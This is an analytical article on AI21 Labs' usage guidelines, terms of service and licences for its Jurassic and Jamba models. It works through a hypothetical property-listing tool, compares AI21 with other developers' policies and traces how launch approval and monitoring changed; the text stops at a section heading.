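# AI21 Labs' Usage Guidelines for Its Jurassic and Jamba Models

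## What the guidelines are and whom they bind

Amnon Shashua, Yoav Shoham and Ori Goshen founded AI21 Labs, an Israeli artificial intelligence company, in 2017. It develops large language models, which generate text in response to a written request (a "prompt"). Customers use the models through AI21 Studio, a website and programming interface (API) for developers. The earlier models, Jurassic-1 (2021) and Jurassic-2 (2023), were closed, so customers could send them prompts but could not obtain the model files. The later Jamba models are available through the API and also as open weights, model files that people can download and run on their own machines under a licence.

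AI21's *Usage Guidelines*, about a page long and published on the "Responsible Use" page of its documentation, apply to customers who build on its Jurassic and Jamba models. The five numbered rules forbid certain activities, set conditions for applications that show generated text to people, require a minimum amount of developer-written text in each prompt, and restrict automated decisions and profiling. Customers must comply with the rules to use AI21 Studio, and AI21 reserves the right to limit or suspend a customer's access if it believes the customer has broken them.

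### An acceptable use policy and a model card

The guidelines serve as AI21's acceptable use policy. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), developers commonly use that name for policies with legally binding restrictions on how their models are used. Developers of open-weight models increasingly put such restrictions in the licence, while developers of closed models often put them in their terms of service. AI21 has done both, so its customers are not all bound by the same text.

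Unlike the guidelines, a model card describes a model to people who are deciding whether and how to use it. AI21's (2025) card for Jamba 1.5 Mini on Microsoft's Azure cloud, last updated in June 2025, gives the model's size (52 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time), the cut-off date of its training data (5 March 2024) and its test results, such as 69.7 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It also lists weaknesses, including a bias towards Western and English-language material. These descriptions place no obligations on customers. For example, AI21 warns in the card that Jamba can perpetuate stereotypes, but the rule against building automated systems that deny people benefits because of traits such as religion or ethnicity is in the guidelines. AI21 also uses the card to remind customers that they must follow its terms and guidelines, but that obligation comes from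 the contract.

### The company in 2026

AI21 has changed its business sharply since it drew up these contracts. On 18 May 2026 the company announced that it would lay off 110 of its 180 employees, stop selling its language models as standalone products, and concentrate on Maestro, its system for managing AI agents, according to Globes' *Shashua’s AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees*. A day later, Calcalist's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* reported that AI21 would also stop developing Jamba.

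Accounts of who owns AI21 partly conflict. The company had discussed a sale to Nebius, a cloud infrastructure company. AI21 told Calcalist that the talks had ended in a commercial partnership and denied that it had been sold, but the newspaper's sources described a payment of tens of millions of dollars for the engineering team. Shashua has since told AI21 that he intends to leave the company and its board, according to Calcalist's *Amnon Shashua to leave AI21 after nine years*. In November 2026, Gilad (2026) interviewed Shoham and Goshen as the remaining founders about the crisis and a new product, in the Hebrew-language Globes piece *We Went Through Five Stages of Grief in an Hour*. AI21 therefore still appears to be a separate company, with Nvidia, Google and Intel among its investors.

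It is harder to tell whether Studio still accepts new customers. The guidelines, which refer to Studio, were still online in August 2026. The Studio changelog, which AI21 (2025) last updated in December 2025, contained no closure notice in September 2026. Neither fact shows that a new customer can still buy access to the models alone. For customers with active subscriptions, the contracts discussed below are still the relevant documents.

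### Which text applies

The answer depends on how the user obtained the model and, for downloaded weights, on the version.

| How the user obtained the model | Contract | Rules on use |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Studio or API | AI21 Models Terms of Service, November 2024 | The usage guidelines, plus further bans in the terms |
| Cloud marketplace or other reseller | The same terms, even where the reseller's contract differs | The same |
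| Download of Jamba 1.5, 1.6 or Mini 1.7 | Jamba Open Model License, August 2024 | A separate policy with no text that can be found |
| Download of Jamba2 Mini | Apache-2.0, a standard open-source licence | No acceptable use policy |

### Studio and the API

A customer who breaks the guidelines breaks a contract, the AI21 Models Terms of Service of 4 November 2024 (AI21, 2024). The terms define "Usage Policies" as the Responsible Use policy, whose web address they give, and any other usage policies mentioned in the documentation. They define "Documentation" as operational guides and manuals, with the Usage Policies as the example. Clause 4.7 requires customers to use both the service and its output in accordance with the Documentation, which becomes part of the agreement. Customers need not sign the terms, because registering for the service or using it counts as acceptance.

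The connection was looser in the Studio terms of 3 August 2023. AI21 (2023) required customers to comply with "Developer Documentation", which included technical documentation, usage guidelines and other requirements from the company. The definition gave no title or web address, so customers had to work out which pages AI21 meant. The guidelines plainly fit the description, though, so the practical result was probably the same.

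AI21 can also change the guidelines without renegotiating anything. The 2023 terms promised customers notice of amendments to the terms and a seven-day delay before they took effect. For the guidelines, the company only asks customers, in *Jamba*, its documentation page for the model family, to check back periodically.

AI21's contract is with the customer. When someone signs up with an organisation's email address, the organisation is the customer, and it is responsible for its employees, its contractors and any affiliated companies it lets use the service. Members of the public who chat with a customer's application have no contract with AI21 under these terms, so the developer has to design and run the application to stay within the rules. To do this, the developer needs to read the terms as well as the guidelines, because clause 4.2 of the terms has its own prohibitions, and the one on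 providing medical or financial advice does not appear in the guidelines.

The 2024 terms cover models that AI21 supplies for a customer's own servers, but the guidelines refer throughout to "AI21 Studio". Read literally, a ban on using Studio for fraud does not cover a copy of Jamba that runs elsewhere. AI21 evidently intends a wider scope, since its Jamba page offers private deployment and makes compliance with the guidelines a condition of using Jamba. Clause 4.7 supports that reading because it applies the documentation to the service as a whole. Still, the guidelines would have been clearer if they named the models.

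### Resellers and cloud platforms

In 2023, AI21's terms normally applied to customers who bought Studio access through a reseller, and only the payment went through the reseller. But if a customer had also signed the reseller's own licence or services agreement, AI21's terms did not apply, and AI21 treated the subscription as granted by the reseller. The guidelines then bound the customer only if the reseller had included them, or something like them, in its own contract.

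AI21 closed this gap in 2024. Its terms now govern the customer's use of the service "notwithstanding anything to the contrary" in the agreement with the reseller, and the reseller cannot alter them. The terms expressly count marketplace platform providers as resellers, so a company that negotiates a more permissive contract with such a provider is still bound by the guidelines.

On Azure, for example, AI21 itself offers Jamba 1.5 Large through the Azure Marketplace and can change the terms of use and the price, according to Microsoft's *How to deploy AI21's Jamba family models with Azure Machine Learning studio*. The customer subscribes to that offer during deployment, and the Azure model card restates that customers must follow AI21's guidelines. Microsoft also runs prompts and responses through classifiers that look for harmful content, but a prompt may pass them and still belong to an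 application that AI21 forbids.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has also offered the models. Its page *AI21 Labs in Amazon Bedrock* still presented Jamba 1.5 in July 2026, although AI21 had set 6 May 2025 as the deprecation date for the same models on its own API. A cloud customer may therefore be using a model that AI21 no longer serves directly. That customer should check which terms came with the cloud subscription, because the 2024 reseller clause covers only partners that AI21 has authorised to sell subscriptions to its service.

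### Downloaded Jamba weights

People who download Jamba from a public repository get their rights from AI21's *Jamba Open Model License Agreement* (25 August 2024). Downloading the model does not in itself bind them to the Studio contract. AI21 wrote the licence for Jamba 1.5 and, according to its model cards for Jamba 1.6 and Jamba Mini 1.7, kept it for later releases. The licence is free of charge and lets users modify and redistribute the model, but it restricts who may do so and for what purpose.

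The main commercial restriction is a revenue limit. If a licensee and its affiliates together earn more than 50 million US dollars a year from any source, the licensee may not use the model for any primarily commercial purpose. Internal business operations count as commercial use, so a retailer with 60 million dollars in sales could not use Jamba to sort its internal email. Commercial use above the limit ends the licence automatically, but organisations of any size may still use the model for non-commercial research.

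The licence gives government bodies no rights. This exclusion also covers agencies, political subdivisions and "quasi-governmental" entities, which would include a city council and might include a public university. These bodies must ask AI21 for a separate licence, and AI21 may refuse. Larger companies with commercial plans also need a separate agreement. It is unclear how easily either group could get one now that AI21 has stopped selling its models as separate products.

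Anyone who passes on Jamba, a modified version of it, or a product or service that incorporates either must also give the recipient a copy of the licence and impose its provisions on them. If the distributor's own terms conflict with the licence, the licence prevails. The licence reaches further down the chain than the Studio contract does, because a firm that builds a product on downloaded weights has to bind its own customers to AI21's conditions.

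Those conditions require licensees to comply with applicable law and with a "Jamba Open Model Acceptable Use Policy", which the licence incorporates by reference. The web address that AI21 gives for this policy is that of the licence itself, which a copy of AI21's model card also lists as its licence link. The licence contains no list of forbidden uses, and no separate text of the policy can be found.

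The wording of the licence does not support the assumption that the usage guidelines fill the gap. It refers to a policy with a different title, and its final section describes the licence as the entire agreement between the parties on its subject. Following the guidelines is still prudent, since a developer who does so will probably avoid most conduct AI21 would object to, but it is not a demonstrable contractual duty. A licensee can be certain only of the duty to comply with the law, including export controls and sanctions, and with the licence's own conditions.

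Enforcement is also weaker on this route. AI21 can cut off a Studio account, and the 2024 terms let it use log files to enforce the agreement. It can terminate a downloader's licence and demand that they erase every copy, but it first has to learn of the breach. AI21 advertises that private deployment of Jamba gives the model vendor "zero data visibility".

The missing policy doesn't matter for Jamba2 Mini, one of the newest models. AI21 released its weights in January 2026 under Apache-2.0, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Jamba*. That licence has no revenue limit, no exclusion of governments and no acceptable use policy. AI21's Jamba page covers Jamba2 Mini and still makes the guidelines a condition of using Jamba, but a general sentence in the documentation probably can't withdraw permissions the company has already granted with the files. The guidelines do apply when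 a customer uses the model through AI21's API.

### Internal use by default

Under the 2024 terms, AI21 lets customers use the model's output only in line with an "Output Use Case", the purpose named in the order or in a signed addendum. If neither names one, the contract limits the customer to "internal, non-production, and non-commercial use only". Customers therefore need to check for a named purpose before they launch an application, even though AI21 says in the guidelines that those who comply may "power applications with live users without any additional approval".

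The guidelines give a customer service chatbot as an example of a permitted application, but the 2024 contract terms can prohibit one. If a small firm signs up online and its order names no use case, the contract's default does not allow the chatbot, because it is in production, serves outsiders and has a commercial purpose. The 2023 terms expressly gave customers the right to display output to the end users of their applications.

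The two texts can be reconciled, because the permission in the guidelines depends on compliance with AI21's requirements, which include the terms of service. On this reading, the permission removes the need for separate approval before launch but doesn't expand the rights the customer bought. A customer could reply that the guidelines, including the permission, are also part of the contract. The first reading seems stronger, since the default was written specifically for orders that name no purpose, while the permission is general and conditional. A customer can avoid the problem by having AI21 name the live application in the order.

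Clause 3.3 of the agreement limits pilots and evaluation products to internal evaluation, excludes production use and overrides any conflicting terms. The guidelines allow a demo or closed beta with fewer than 100 monthly users to go ahead without special requirements, but a developer on a free trial cannot rely on that example to let in outside testers.

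## Checking an application against the rules

A hypothetical company uses Jamba through AI21 Studio for a tool that drafts property listings from the details estate agents enter. The number of agents using it each month grows from 40 to 5,000. The company then lets the tool post listings to a public property site, adds tenant screening and finally offers mortgage advice. We assume that the company's order with AI21 covers a live, commercial listing tool. The verdicts below are based on the guidelines as they stood in August 2026 and the terms of service of November 2024.

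| Step | Verdict | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|
| 40 agents a month use the tool | Allowed, if the agents know that a machine writes the text | Rule 2, on disclosure |
| 5,000 agents a month use it | Allowed, if they can also report harmful text | Rule 2, on reporting |
| The tool posts listings straight to a public site | Forbidden until a person checks each listing | Rule 2, on automatic posting |
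| The tool rejects prospective tenants by itself | Forbidden | Rule 4 if protected characteristics play a part, otherwise clause 7.6 of the terms |
| The tool gives mortgage advice | Forbidden | Clause 4.2(o) of the terms |

### Forbidden activities (rule 1)

In rule 1, AI21 bans illegal activities and gives hate speech, gambling, child pornography and intellectual property violations as examples. It also bans harassment, victimisation, intimidation, fraud, spam, misinformation, the promotion of self-harm, the glorification of violent events and incitement to violence. It does not define any of these terms.

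AI21 gives no reasons for the list, but in 2022 it and Cohere, another developer, helped write OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models*. The three companies recommended guidelines that prohibit material harm to individuals, communities and society, "such as through spam, fraud, or astroturfing" (fake grassroots campaigns). Rule 1 probably has the same aim.

The listing tool passes this rule, since advertising a flat is lawful. But in the United States, the Fair Housing Act forbids advertisements that state a preference for tenants of a particular religion, so an agent who asked the tool for such a listing would be using it for an illegal activity.

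AI21 includes hate speech and gambling among its examples of illegal activities, but most hate speech is lawful in the United States, and many countries license gambling. Clause 4.2(o) of AI21's terms bans hateful content whether or not it is illegal. Clause 7.5 also gives gambling as an example of an illegal activity, so a licensed bookmaker that wants help with its marketing still can't tell whether AI21 forbids gambling everywhere or only where the law does.

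The bookmaker should get a written answer before it builds anything. Courts in many countries read unclear wording against the party that drafted it, but clause 14.20 rules out that argument.

The ban on misinformation is also very broad. Kevin Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* calls it a wholesale ban and contrasts it with the approach of the Technology Innovation Institute, a developer in the United Arab Emirates whose policy banned only verifiable disinformation intended to cause harm. Read literally, AI21's ban would cover a property listing that describes a two-bedroom flat as having three bedrooms. Language models make such mistakes often enough that nearly every application would break the rule.

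AI21 more likely means applications that people use to spread falsehoods, because it introduces the list as a list of "activities". Clause 7.6 of the AI21 terms covers ordinary errors. It requires the customer to verify that output is suitable for its purpose and to warn end users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. The listing company therefore needs to show agents a warning that the guidelines don't mention.

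### Text that people will read (rule 2)

Rule 2 covers applications that present generated text directly to people. However few users an application has, its developer must not lead the first person who views the text to believe that a human wrote it. AI21 gives the example of a copywriting tool, whose developer must tell the marketing professionals who use it that the text is machine-generated. The marketers may then present the text as their own. Chatbot developers must make it clear to users that they are corresponding with a machine.

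The rule is probably meant to protect people from deception and give the first reader a reason to check the text. With 40 users, the company can comply by putting a label next to each draft. It doesn't have to tell house-hunters, because the agent is the first reader.

Clause 7.6 of the AI21 terms is stricter on this point. The customer may not represent output as human-generated when it wasn't, and the clause isn't limited to the first reader. Suppose an estate agency has its own contract with AI21 and publishes generated listings as "written by our local experts". The copywriting example seems to allow this, but clause 7.6 forbids it. AI21 doesn't specify which text prevails. The precedence clause, 14.3, covers only conflicts between the agreement and an order or a statement of work. The agency can avoid the problem by publishing the listings without saying who wrote them.

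Once more than 100 people a month use an application, the developer must also give them a way to report generated text as harmful. AI21 suggests a "flag as inappropriate" button or something similar, and tells developers to monitor the reports and respond appropriately. It warns that its models may produce biased or offensive content, so the reports are presumably meant to catch what testing missed. The listing company has 5,000 users, so it needs a way for them to report text and someone to read the reports.

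The wording is unclear about applications with exactly 100 users. The duty begins with "more than 100" people, but the example exempts applications with "fewer than 100". The duty probably doesn't apply at exactly 100, because AI21 writes in the same example that developers need the button once they "exceed 100 monthly users". A growing company should build the button before it passes 100 users.

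Who counts as a user matters more. If 40 estate agents use the tool to produce listings that 10,000 house-hunters read, the most natural reading is that the tool has 40 users, because the house-hunters use only the property site. The company would then not need a reporting feature, even though thousands of people might see an offensive listing.

AI21 doesn't ask developers to forward the reports either, whereas Cohere's *Usage Policy* asks customers to notify Cohere immediately of any violation, including one in the model's output.

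The company's next step, automatic posting, breaks rule 2. AI21 forbids developers from posting generated text without human intervention on any public website or platform where more than 100 people could view it. The limit applies to potential viewers, so the rule covers a listing on an open property site even if only a dozen people read it. The company can comply by having an agent check each listing before it goes live.

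In AI21's examples, a developer may build a bot for a team's seven-person Slack channel, but may build a Twitter bot only if a human checks each tweet before it goes out. A customer service bot may talk to any number of customers if each conversation is one-to-one. The rule seems meant to stop developers from flooding public spaces with text that nobody has read. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, four of the other 29 developers (BigCode, BigScience, Cohere and Databricks) also prohibited automated posting.

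The rule doesn't make clear whether "human intervention" includes one click that approves 200 listings at once. The Twitter example requires a check of every post, and developers should follow that example. The rule also leaves unclear whether a bot may post in a company's 500-person Slack workspace. The workspace isn't public, so the rule seems to allow it, but AI21's choice of a seven-person channel suggests that size matters even in private.

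### Sixty characters of prompt (rule 3)

The prompt for any "completion request" must contain at least 60 characters, or about ten words, that the application's users did not write. AI21 adds that the developer should write this text to produce the desired functionality. The rule probably exists to stop customers from reselling bare access to the model through an empty text box. An older version of AI21's *Responsible use*, online in August 2024, supports this explanation because it exempted custom models, which AI21 had trained further on a customer's own examples. Such a model already has a specific function, so written instructions are less necessary.

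The threshold is a poor measure of whether an application has a purpose. The instruction "Write a 120-word property listing from the details below." describes the listing tool well but fails because it has only 57 characters. "You are a helpful assistant. Answer every question as fully as you can." passes with 71, although it turns the model into a general chatbot. The listing company can comply by adding a sentence about style.

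The rule is also harder to apply to chat models. A completion model continues a single piece of text, so the developer's part is easy to identify. A chat model receives a series of messages, usually with the developer's standing instructions in a separate "system" message. Those instructions should count as prompt text because they serve the same purpose, but the rule doesn't mention them. A developer who includes them in every request would comply on any sensible reading.

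Retrieved documents are harder to classify. If the tool adds a floor plan description from a database to the prompt, the agent didn't write that text, but the developer didn't craft it either. The safe course is to write 60 characters of instructions, not counting the documents.

### Automated decisions and profiling (rules 4 and 5)

Rule 4 concerns automated decisions that may deny people benefits, refuse them a service or otherwise substantially harm their wellbeing "based on protected characteristics", such as ethnicity or religion. The reason AI21 gives in the rule is that language models can generate content biased against particular groups.

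On a narrow reading, AI21 forbids only decisions based on a protected characteristic. The listing company could then let the model reject tenants because of low income, but not because of their religion. On a broad reading, the rule covers any automated decision that the model's bias might affect, including one where the model isn't given an applicant's ethnicity but might infer it from a name or address. The grammar supports the narrow reading, but AI21's stated reason supports the broad one, because a biased model can discriminate without being told to.

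This uncertainty matters less for customers on the 2024 terms. Clause 7.6 of the AI21 terms forbids automatic decision-making, including profiling, that has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, and it doesn't mention protected characteristics. Refusing someone a home almost certainly has such an effect, so the company can't let the tool reject applicants, even on income alone.

A human decision-maker may still use the tool's output, but clause 7.6 forbids relying on it "in isolation". An agent who reads the full application and uses a generated summary as an aid would probably comply, but one who approves every recommendation without reading the application would not.

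Clause 7.4 also makes tenant screening harder. Customers may not submit sensitive data unless the service specifically asks for it. Sensitive data includes payment card data, certain non-public financial information and the special categories in European data protection law, such as health and religion. The company would have to remove much of this from a typical tenancy application before sending it to the model.

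Rule 5 bans using Studio to classify or profile people by protected characteristics. AI21 names racial or ethnic background, religion, political views and private health data, but the word "like" shows that these are only examples. A use can break the rule without harming anyone or leading to a decision about them. If the company used the model to guess applicants' religion from their names and suggest neighbourhoods to them, it would break rule 5 even if every applicant found a home.

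This ban closely follows the 2022 recommendations. In their joint statement, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 gave "classifying people based on protected characteristics" as an example of a high-risk use that guidelines should prohibit.

Rule 5 has no exceptions, which makes it too broad in places. A hospital that used Jamba to sort patient records by diagnosis would be classifying people by private health data, even if the goal was to improve their care. Yet in its terms, AI21 offers customers the contract that US law requires for handling patients' health information, so it seems to expect some medical customers. The rule probably targets discriminatory profiling, but a hospital would still need AI21 to confirm this.

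### Bans that appear only in the terms

The company's last step, mortgage advice, falls under clause 4.2(o) of the AI21 terms, which forbids customers to use the technology for "providing any medical or financial advice". Because the clause covers "any" advice, adding a disclaimer or having a qualified adviser supervise would not make it permissible. AI21 doesn't define advice, so the company might be able to explain in general terms how a fixed-rate mortgage works, but recommending a particular mortgage to a buyer would clearly break the clause.

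AI21 added this ban after its August 2023 terms, so a developer who last read the contract then could have missed it.

Clause 4.2(o) also prohibits impersonating others, generating malware or defamatory content, and engaging in "any activity that has a high risk of physical or economic harm". The guidelines don't name any of these, although some may overlap with what the guidelines do prohibit. Fraud, for example, often involves impersonation. The ban on economic harm could be broad, since AI21 doesn't explain how high the risk must be or who must bear it. Tenant screening might break it too, because a wrongful rejection can be costly.

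Clause 7.5 also prohibits content for electoral campaigns, so the listing company couldn't offer the same tool to a candidate for mayor. Clause 14.22 excludes activities, such as life support and traffic control, in which a failure could cause death, injury, or damage to property or the environment.

Some customers may be able to negotiate an exception. The restrictions in clause 4.2 apply "except as expressly permitted by" the subscription, and an order can override the terms if it does so expressly. A mortgage broker with enough bargaining power could therefore ask for written permission, but a company that signs up online will probably have to accept the ban.

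A customer that breaks the rules can lose contractual rights and protections as well as its account. AI21 promises to defend customers against claims that authorised use infringes a copyright or patent, but not if they used the service or its output contrary to the documentation, which includes the guidelines. The customer's ownership of the output also depends on compliance. A customer that breaches clause 4.2 loses the contract's protection against liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits.

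### Comparison with other policies in 2024

In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024, when AI21's main models were still Jurassic-2, and sorted their bans into 127 categories. Anthropic's policy covered 69 categories and the Technology Innovation Institute's covered six, while developers of closed models averaged 20. In a blog post with the same title, Klyman listed AI21, Midjourney and Writer among the developers with broad restrictions and little elaboration.

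The table sets his counts beside AI21's current texts.

| Subject of the ban | Developers with an explicit ban, April 2024 | AI21's guidelines, August 2026 | AI21's terms, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 26 of 30 | Yes | Not by name |
| Harassment or abuse | 26 | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy violations | 21 | Only profiling | Yes |
| Discrimination | 21 | Automated decisions and profiling | Not by name |
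| Child harm or sexual abuse material | 21 | Child pornography | Child pornography |
| Political content | 9 | No | Electoral campaigns |
| Medical advice | 8 | No | Yes |
| Weapons | 7 | No | No |
| Surveillance | 7 | No | Unauthorised covert surveillance |

The guidelines' most notable omission is a general ban on privacy violations, a ban that 21 developers had. The guidelines also lack bans on impersonation, malware and adult pornography, which Klyman lists among the content that developers commonly prohibit. The terms cover impersonation and malware. Neither text mentions weapons or adult pornography, though the ban on "promoting harmful activities" in clause 4.2(o) might cover some weapons-related uses.

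The study makes AI21 look more permissive than it was, because Klyman treated the guidelines as AI21's policy. For instance, he does not include AI21 among the nine developers that prohibited political content, although its August 2023 terms already barred customers from generating content for electoral campaigns. The comparison is therefore more useful for judging the guidelines than for judging what customers had agreed to.

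Other developers have changed their policies since then. Writer's restrictions were part of its general terms in 2024, but they are now in a separate *Acceptable use policy* with a section on high-risk uses. Cohere describes its list of prohibited activities as "illustrative, not exhaustive", which allows it to object to harmful uses it did not foresee. AI21's guidelines forbid "any of the following activities", so a customer could reasonably treat that list as complete, apart from the open category of illegal activities.

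### AI21's statement to the OECD

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, publishes companies' answers to a questionnaire on how they manage AI risks. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, dated 20 March 2025, AI21 made two claims about its guidelines.

In response to the questionnaire's privacy question, AI21 said that it protects privacy and intellectual property at every stage of development, and that it also enforces these protections through its guidelines and terms. Rule 1 forbids violations of intellectual property, but the guidelines contain little on privacy beyond rule 5. A developer could put a private person's telephone number into a public listing without breaking any numbered rule, unless doing so was illegal. The terms support AI21's privacy claim much better, because they restrict sensitive data and require customers to respect privacy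 rights.

Rule 2 and clause 7.6 support AI21's other claim, that its guidelines and terms require customers not to mislead users about interactions with its models. But the question was how users can know that they are interacting with an AI system, and the guidelines require only that the first reader know. AI21 also reported that several of its 60 "tenets", its standards for model behaviour, prohibit its models from presenting themselves as human. This helps people who talk to a chatbot, but not people who read text published by someone else. For that problem, AI21 reported that it was developing technology to identify generated content, but it declined to give details because disclosure could make the technology less effective. For now, a house-hunter who reads an agent-approved listing may have no way of knowing that Jamba wrote it.

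## How launch approval and the wording changed, 2021 to 2026

When AI21 opened Studio in 2021, developers who wanted to serve large numbers of users had to apply for approval first. AI21 had dropped this requirement by August 2024, and it now relies on monitoring and suspension under its contracts. The bans in the guidelines did not change between August 2024 and August 2026.

### The 2021 launch

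AI21 Labs opened Studio as a public beta in August 2021. Anyone could sign up and immediately send prompts to the largest Jurassic-1 model. The company advertised this immediate access as an advantage over OpenAI's GPT-3. When Jurassic-2 launched in 2023, Goshen said that no company before AI21 had let the public use such models without a waiting list, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New language model to tackle AI misinformation released by AI21 Labs*.

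To reduce misuse, AI21 capped the amount of text that developers could generate in the open beta. Developers who wanted to serve "production-scale traffic" needed a custom model, and AI21 manually reviewed every application for one. Once approved, they could increase their usage and pay for what they used.

AI21's press release did not give the criteria for approval. Its launch post, *Announcing AI21 Studio and Jurassic-1 Language Models*, did not mention the review, so a developer who read only the post could have built a product without knowing that AI21 might refuse to let it grow. According to the post, developers could train a custom model with as few as 50 to 100 examples, and the finished model would be "immediately available".

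The review was one of the few safeguards AI21 had at the time. VentureBeat reported that the company was not using toxicity filters or training the models on data chosen to teach them particular values. Os Keyes, a University of Washington researcher with early access, used preset scenarios to get the models to produce antisemitic statements. When asked about bias, AI21 said its engineers had found Jurassic-1 "marginally less biased" than GPT-3 on StereoSet, a test for stereotypes. Reviewing applications could not remove the bias, but it let AI21 refuse uses where biased output would do the most harm.

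### When the approval requirement ended

The earliest dated copy of the guidelines that allows live applications "without any additional approval" is a printout from 8 August 2024. AI21 made this change after August 2021 and probably by about April 2024, since the printed page is marked "Updated 4 months ago".

Other evidence doesn't narrow this interval much. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a Stanford-led scoring of how much AI developers disclose, listed the Responsible Use page among AI21's documents in October 2023. The page existed by then, but the listing doesn't give its wording. On an undated web page from the Jurassic-2 period, AI21 Labs told developers that a custom model was "just 3 clicks away" and that trained models were "deployed immediately". This is weak evidence that manual review had ended, because AI21 had made a similar promise in 2021, when the review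 was in force.

AI21 Labs may have relaxed its launch approval requirement before 2023. When it launched Jurassic-2, it said that companies had used Jurassic-1 to power "thousands of live applications". Reviewing that many by hand would have been a heavy burden for a company that had only around 40 employees in 2021. However, some of the applications could have been small enough to run within the beta's limits.

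The August 2023 terms contained no approval step for launching an application. However, they let customers show end users output only from "Trained Models", AI21's contractual name for custom models. Customers could use the rest of Studio for internal purposes and to develop an application. Read literally, the contract still required a custom model for a live product, as in 2021, even if AI21 no longer reviewed each one.

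### What changed in the text after 2024

AI21's August 2026 text is almost identical to the one from August 2024. The table lists the differences that go beyond formatting.

| Passage | August 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract that customers must follow | "Terms of Use" | "Terms of Service" |
| Advice to check the guidelines periodically | Yes | No |
| Contact for questions about the guidelines | safety@ai21.com | None |
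| Rule 3, 60 characters of prompt | Exempts custom models | No exemption |
| Purpose of the "flag as inappropriate" button | Collecting "negative feedback" | Collecting "feedback" |
| Paper linked for an evaluation of bias | Jurassic-1 paper | Jamba 1.5 paper |

The passages are also missing from the full documentation file that contains AI21 Labs' *Changelog*, so AI21 made these deletions itself. The changelog entries, which run from March to December 2025, include no change to the guidelines, so the edits can't be dated more precisely.

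Only the change to rule 3 affects what developers must do. In 2024, a company that had trained a custom model on 100 pairs of property details and finished listings could send the model new details alone. Now it must add 60 characters of its own text to every prompt.

AI21 doesn't explain the deletion. One likely reason is that fewer customers now train models inside Studio. The documentation's fine-tuning page describes how to train downloaded Jamba weights. But the November 2024 terms still provide for custom models trained through AI21's service, so the exemption may have mattered to some customers.

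Such a customer could easily have missed the change, because AI21 also removed the advice to recheck the page. Similar advice remains on the separate Jamba page. The email address is still listed on a page about safety research, where AI21 invites people to report vulnerabilities, suspected misuse and "any other safety-related concerns". A developer who is unsure about a rule can still write to it.

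The other edits have little effect. The contract was already titled "Terms of Service" in 2023, so AI21 was probably correcting a mistake when it changed the name. Developers must still let users report harmful text, whether AI21 calls the reports "feedback" or "negative feedback".

Neither version names Jurassic or Jamba, so AI21 could carry the rules over from one model family to the other with little rewriting. AI21 still uses a Twitter bot as an example, although Twitter became X in 2023. The rule against automatic posting is at least as old as April 2024, when Klyman quoted its current wording in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*.

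### Monitoring and suspension

Without prior approval, AI21 has to find violations after an application launches. The August 2023 terms let AI21 monitor any activity on Studio from its own systems, partly to check compliance. The terms listed examples of what it could monitor, including the number of deployed instances and API calls, the model version, and the length of inputs and outputs. AI21 can use such data to spot a sudden jump in traffic, but not to tell whether a customer is generating spam or property listings. But the clause wasn't limited to these examples, and the terms barred customers from interfering with the monitoring.

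The same terms let AI21 review applications after launch. Customers had to make reasonable efforts to reduce any societal harm their applications caused, and had to answer AI21's questions about those efforts. AI21 could use the answers to assess compliance. The clauses on customer content and output in the November 2024 terms contain no such duty.

Instead, AI21 gave itself more specific powers in 2024. Besides using log files for enforcement, it may examine a customer's content to investigate a suspected violation if it has a good-faith belief or has received a complaint (clause 7.7). It may also audit a customer's use of the service or appoint someone else to do so (clause 6.7), and the customer must give the auditor any access AI21 reasonably requests. But the audit clause is in the section on payment, and its example is calculating extra fees. A customer might therefore object if AI21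 used it to inspect how an application labels generated text.

If a customer's order includes "Traceless Operations" (clause 7.10), AI21 doesn't keep the content of the completion requests the customer marks, only billing data such as the length of the generated text. A law firm with confidential files would have good reason to want this, but it means AI21 can't read the text if someone later complains about it.

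Clause 13.4 of the 2024 terms gives AI21 a slightly narrower right to suspend access than the guidelines do. It allows a temporary suspension that AI21 considers necessary because of a breach of the subscription. A breach of the guidelines should qualify, because the subscription lets customers use the service only in accordance with AI21's documentation. Neither the guidelines nor the clause requires a warning, sets a maximum length for the suspension or offers an appeal.

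Termination is slower because AI21 must normally give the customer 30 days to correct a material breach, unless the breach can't be corrected. AI21 can also end the contract without giving a reason, with 30 days' notice, but must then refund any unused prepaid fees. The listing company from the previous section could launch on the day its tool is ready, but it could lose access overnight.

AI21 also began to rely more on safeguards in the models themselves. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024), a transparency report on Jurassic-2, includes AI21's instructions to an outside testing company. The testers were to try up to 15,000 prompts and check the responses for bias, toxicity and safety "in alignment with our responsible use guidelines". If a response was poor, they wrote a better one for later training. This testing can make a model less likely to produce hateful text, but it can't ensure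 that customers tell their users that a machine wrote the text.

### Prior review or open access

The main advantage of prior review is that it can stop a harmful application before it reaches anyone. It also suits rules that AI21 can't easily check from its own systems. Logs may contain prompts and responses, but they don't show whether the listing tool discloses that a machine wrote the text, whether an agent checks each listing, or whether users can report harmful output. A reviewer could ask the company behind the tool to demonstrate all three.

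However, a reviewer approves an application as it is at the time, and applications change. The listing tool would probably have passed a review when it had 40 users and only drafted text, before the company added tenant screening. Reviewers may also look for the wrong dangers. *Language model safety and misuse* reported that misuse of models through OpenAI's API often took different forms from the ones the company had feared most. Monitoring, by contrast, covers what customers actually do for as long as they use the service.

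Prior review also delays every developer, including the many who plan nothing harmful. The delay is worst for small developers, who may have no income from an application until it launches. Klyman argues that use restrictions can discourage misuse even when enforcement is weak, because most companies and users are not bad actors. His argument supports open access, but he also warns that enforcement may require close monitoring of users, which could violate their privacy if their data is poorly protected.

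The better approach probably depends on the application. If a listing tool produces an offensive draft, an agent can delete it, so a review before launch is hardly worth the delay. If a tool wrongly rejects tenants, they may have lost the flat by the time AI21 notices, so a review would be worthwhile. AI21's 2021 system required approval based on traffic rather than risk, so a small but dangerous application could avoid review while a large and harmless one had to wait. Today AI21 bans some of the riskiest uses outright, including automated decisions with serious effects on people.

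### The 2022 joint statement

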